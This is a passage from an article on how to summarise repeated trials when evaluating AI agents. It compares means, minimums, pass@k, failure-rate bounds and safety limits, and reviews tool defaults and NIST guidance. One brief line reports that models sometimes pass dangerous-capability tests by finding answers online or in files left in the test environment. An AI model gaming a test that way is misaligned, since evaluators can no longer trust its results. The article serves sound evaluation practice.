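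Unlike the observed minimum, this figure improves as clean trials accumulate, so it rewards thorough testing. The encyclopedia notes that the rule seems too pessimistic and describes versions that combine the lowest expected utility with a best estimate. The rule also can't favour E over D when both have the same number of clean trials, because their bounds are equal and D scores higher.

### Harm that nobody can undo

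Irreversible harm is another reason for caution, even when the probabilities are known. Under expected value, later gains can offset earlier losses, but a catastrophe can end the operation before those gains occur, as when a hospital permanently withdraws an agent after a fatal error.

Suppose the first catastrophe ends all further use but does no other harm. On average, D completes 99 uses before that happens and earns 8,910 points, while E completes 999 uses and earns 79,920. E earns more on average if the operator plans at least 26 uses, and D earns more if the operator plans fewer, so the choice depends on the planned number of uses as well as the failure rate.

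Irreversibility also affects when to decide. Sunstein points out that waiting for more information can turn an uncertain risk into a measurable one, although delay has drawbacks too. An operator who starts with E, or with no agent at all, can switch to D later if further trials show that D is safer than it seemed. An operator who starts with D may switch away from it too late to prevent a permanent loss.

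### A safety limit first, then the average

The operator could also set a maximum acceptable catastrophe rate, reject any system above it, and choose the remaining system with the highest mean score. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a similar rule in aviation, where aircraft systems must meet a reliability target for each category of consequences before they enter service.

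| Highest acceptable catastrophe rate | Systems that pass | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | D and E | D |
| 0.5% | E | E |
| 0.01% | Neither | No deployment |

A ranking by mean or minimum always puts some system first, even when all the candidates are dangerous. A limit can rule out every candidate, which is useful when even the best one isn't safe enough. It also avoids the lexicographic ordering's sensitivity to tiny differences, because the operator treats every rate below the limit as acceptable.

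The main drawback of a limit is its sharp boundary. With a limit of 0.5%, a system with a rate of 0.49% and a mean of 60 ranks above one with a rate of 0.51% and a mean of 95. A limit also implies a penalty for a catastrophe, whether or not the operator intends it. Choosing E over D is consistent with expected value only if that penalty is at least 1,111 points, so an operator who finds that figure far too high should reconsider the limit.

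The operator rarely knows the true rates, so the limit has to apply to an upper bound on the rate. Showing at 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.5% takes 598 trials without a catastrophe. D would almost never pass this test, and E would pass only 55% of the time. A plan with 1,260 trials that allows up to two catastrophes gives the same confidence, and E would pass it 87% of the time. Allowing catastrophes makes sense when they are simulated in a test environment and someone investigates each one.

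### Matching the rule to the use

The table pairs common uses with rules.

| Use | Example | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap tasks that someone can check or repeat | Drafting product descriptions | Mean |
| Typical performance when outside faults disturb some runs | Comparing agents over an unreliable network | Median or trimmed mean |
| Unattended tasks that must succeed every time | Running a monthly payroll | pass^k or worst@k |
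| Tasks that could cause irreversible harm | Managing customer records | Minimum-tier gate with a failure-rate bound, then the mean |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Writing code that exploits a security flaw | Maximum or pass@k |

The mean suits low-stakes tasks because the overall benefit is the sum of the gains and losses on each task. Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to write a description and two minutes to check an agent's draft. An agent with success rate p saves 10p − 2 minutes per description on average, so it is worth using if p is above 20%. The operator needs to know only p.

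When outside faults disturb some runs, a robust rule shows how the system performs without those faults. The evaluator should trim only as much as the faults require. If logs suggest that faults affect about 10% of runs, an interquartile mean gives enough protection and hides fewer real failures than the median. Publishing the ordinary mean as well is useful, since a large difference between the two means is a reason to read the logs.

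For unattended tasks, k is the number of successes the operator needs in a row. An agent needs a success rate of about 99.1% per run to have a 90% chance of completing 12 monthly payroll runs without an error. Worst@k is more informative if a partly correct result has some value.

For irreversible harm, the minimum tier keeps good trials from offsetting a Critical one. But D would pass a ten-trial gate about 90% of the time, so the evaluator has to publish the bound on the failure rate next to the tier.

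The right summary rule for an agent can depend on the job it does. Princeton University's comment recommends that evaluators state whether their claims concern augmentation, where a person stays involved, or automation, where the agent works alone.

### When a high score is the bad outcome

In a test of whether a model can help build a weapon or break into a computer, success is the dangerous result, so the maximum is the most cautious summary and the minimum is the most reassuring.

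Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 2 of 20 attempts. Its minimum and median are 0, and its mean is 10%. Pass@k, estimated as the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include a success, is 45% for k = 5 and 76% for k = 10. An attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a working exploit needs only one success, so pass@k describes the risk better than the mean. The right k depends on how many attempts an attacker can make, which may be far more than the evaluator ran.

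Even 20 failures out of 20 leave room for a success rate of up to 13.9% at 95% confidence.

The maximum can still be too low if the evaluator uses the model badly. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the test measures what the model can do. The guide suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the items and using the rest only for the final result, because tuning on those items too can inflate the score.

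A single success can also be false, because models sometimes find answers online or in files left in the test environment. When the maximum is reported, one such case becomes the headline result. Someone should therefore read the log of any success that decides the outcome, just as they would for a failure that sets a minimum.

### Incentives

A developer who reports a minimum has a reason to run few trials. The developer of D would have a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophe in five trials but only a 5% chance in 300, so a more careful developer who ran 300 would almost always publish a worse result. Reporting a failure-rate bound removes this advantage, because fewer trials without a failure give a weaker bound. The incentive to run few trials also exists in tests for dangerous capabilities, where fewer attempts lower the maximum.

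A developer who chooses the rule after seeing the results can make almost any system look good. In the three-system example, C's developer would report the mean, B's the minimum, and A's the median, which is the only one of the four rules under which A beats B.

If two equally good systems have the same normal distribution of scores and take ten trials each, a developer who chooses between the mean, median and minimum after seeing the scores can find one that puts their system ahead about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a rule fixed in advance.

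Preregistration addresses both problems. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes it, evaluators document, review and approve the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start preparing the model for testing. The draft can name the rule, the number of trials and the limit for passing, with blanks for the scores.

### Tool defaults

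Evaluators who don't choose a rule often get their software's default. Inspect, LatticeFlow and Axiom, a commercial monitoring and evaluation service, all average repeated trials by default. Their other options and definitions differ. The table applies the definitions from LatticeFlow's manual and from Axiom's *Handle non-deterministic outputs* to one item with three successes in five trials.

| Rule | LatticeFlow | Axiom |
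| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Median | Not offered | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0, with custom code |
| pass@5 | 0.990 | 1 |
| pass^5 | 0.078 | 0 |

LatticeFlow uses the plug-in estimator, which raises the observed pass rate to the power k, so a pass rate of 0.6 gives a pass^5 of 0.6⁵. Axiom's pass^k is 1 if every trial passes and 0 otherwise, so k is the number of trials. Running ten trials instead of three therefore makes Axiom's metric much stricter, even though it is still called pass^k.

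In LatticeFlow, the task's definition fixes the aggregation rule, but a user can override the number of trials. A mean still estimates the same quantity when the number of trials changes, but a minimum tends to rise if someone cuts the trials from five to three.

Axiom recommends the mean for general accuracy, pass@k for testing whether a system can ever do something, and pass^k for testing whether it is reliable. These choices are sensible, but the manual's example for the median is less so. It checks whether a response took less than a second, and trials of 0, 1 and 1 have a median of 1, which is a perfect score even though one response in three was too slow. Axiom also suggests starting with three to five trials for typical tasks, which may be enough to reduce noise in a mean over many items, but not to find occasional failures.

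### Official guidance

The US standards institute, NIST, is developing voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. It released a first draft in January 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The draft says that high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", which covers both dangerous capabilities and dangerous failures. It treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

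Princeton University's comment gives the views of its signatories, who include researchers behind the Princeton study of agent reliability. They ask for stronger wording and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They recommend reporting the worst outcomes, the distribution of failure severity and each task's variance across runs, and say evaluators should not present a single run as proof of reliable capability.

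These are good recommendations, but their five runs per task would provide limited evidence about rare failures. Five runs on each of the 26 τ-bench tasks in the Princeton study make 130 trials. If failures occur independently in 1% of trials, there is a 27% chance of seeing none among the 130.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft with more specific advice about aggregation. It suggests using mean accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. It also warns that the choice between pass@k, a majority vote and a mean for each item changes what the test measures.

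However, the guide doesn't specify which worst-case statistic to use, how many trials that statistic needs, or whether the worst case is the highest or the lowest score. It mostly covers capability tests, and it excludes both the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent might delete a database will need other guidance.

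### What to report

A reader should be able to apply a different rule to the same evidence. This requires more than a headline score:

- the intended use, the aggregation rule and the order of aggregation;
- the value of k, the number of items and the number of trials per item;
- the score of every trial, with logs where possible;
- the number of failures in each tier and the number of excluded trials;
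- a confidence interval for the mean and an upper bound on the failure rate.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for AI research agents, similarly recommends reporting the intended claim, the scoring method, and the sample and aggregation unit. The International Network also asks evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and any judge model, and to record the model version and settings.

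A report on D and E might look like this, with 1,260 different tasks, one trial each, and a 0.5% limit on the Critical rate.

| | System D | System E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score (95% interval) | 90.0 (89.4 to 90.6) | 80.0 (79.4 to 80.6) |
| Minimum tier | Critical | Critical |
| Critical trials | 12 of 1,260 | 1 of 1,260 |
| 95% upper bound on the Critical rate | 1.5% | 0.38% |
| Meets the limit | No | Yes |

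A reader who saw only the mean would choose D, and one who saw only the minimum tier could not distinguish D from E. With the failure counts and bounds, an operator who accepts the 0.5% limit can choose E, while one who tolerates no Critical trials can reject both.
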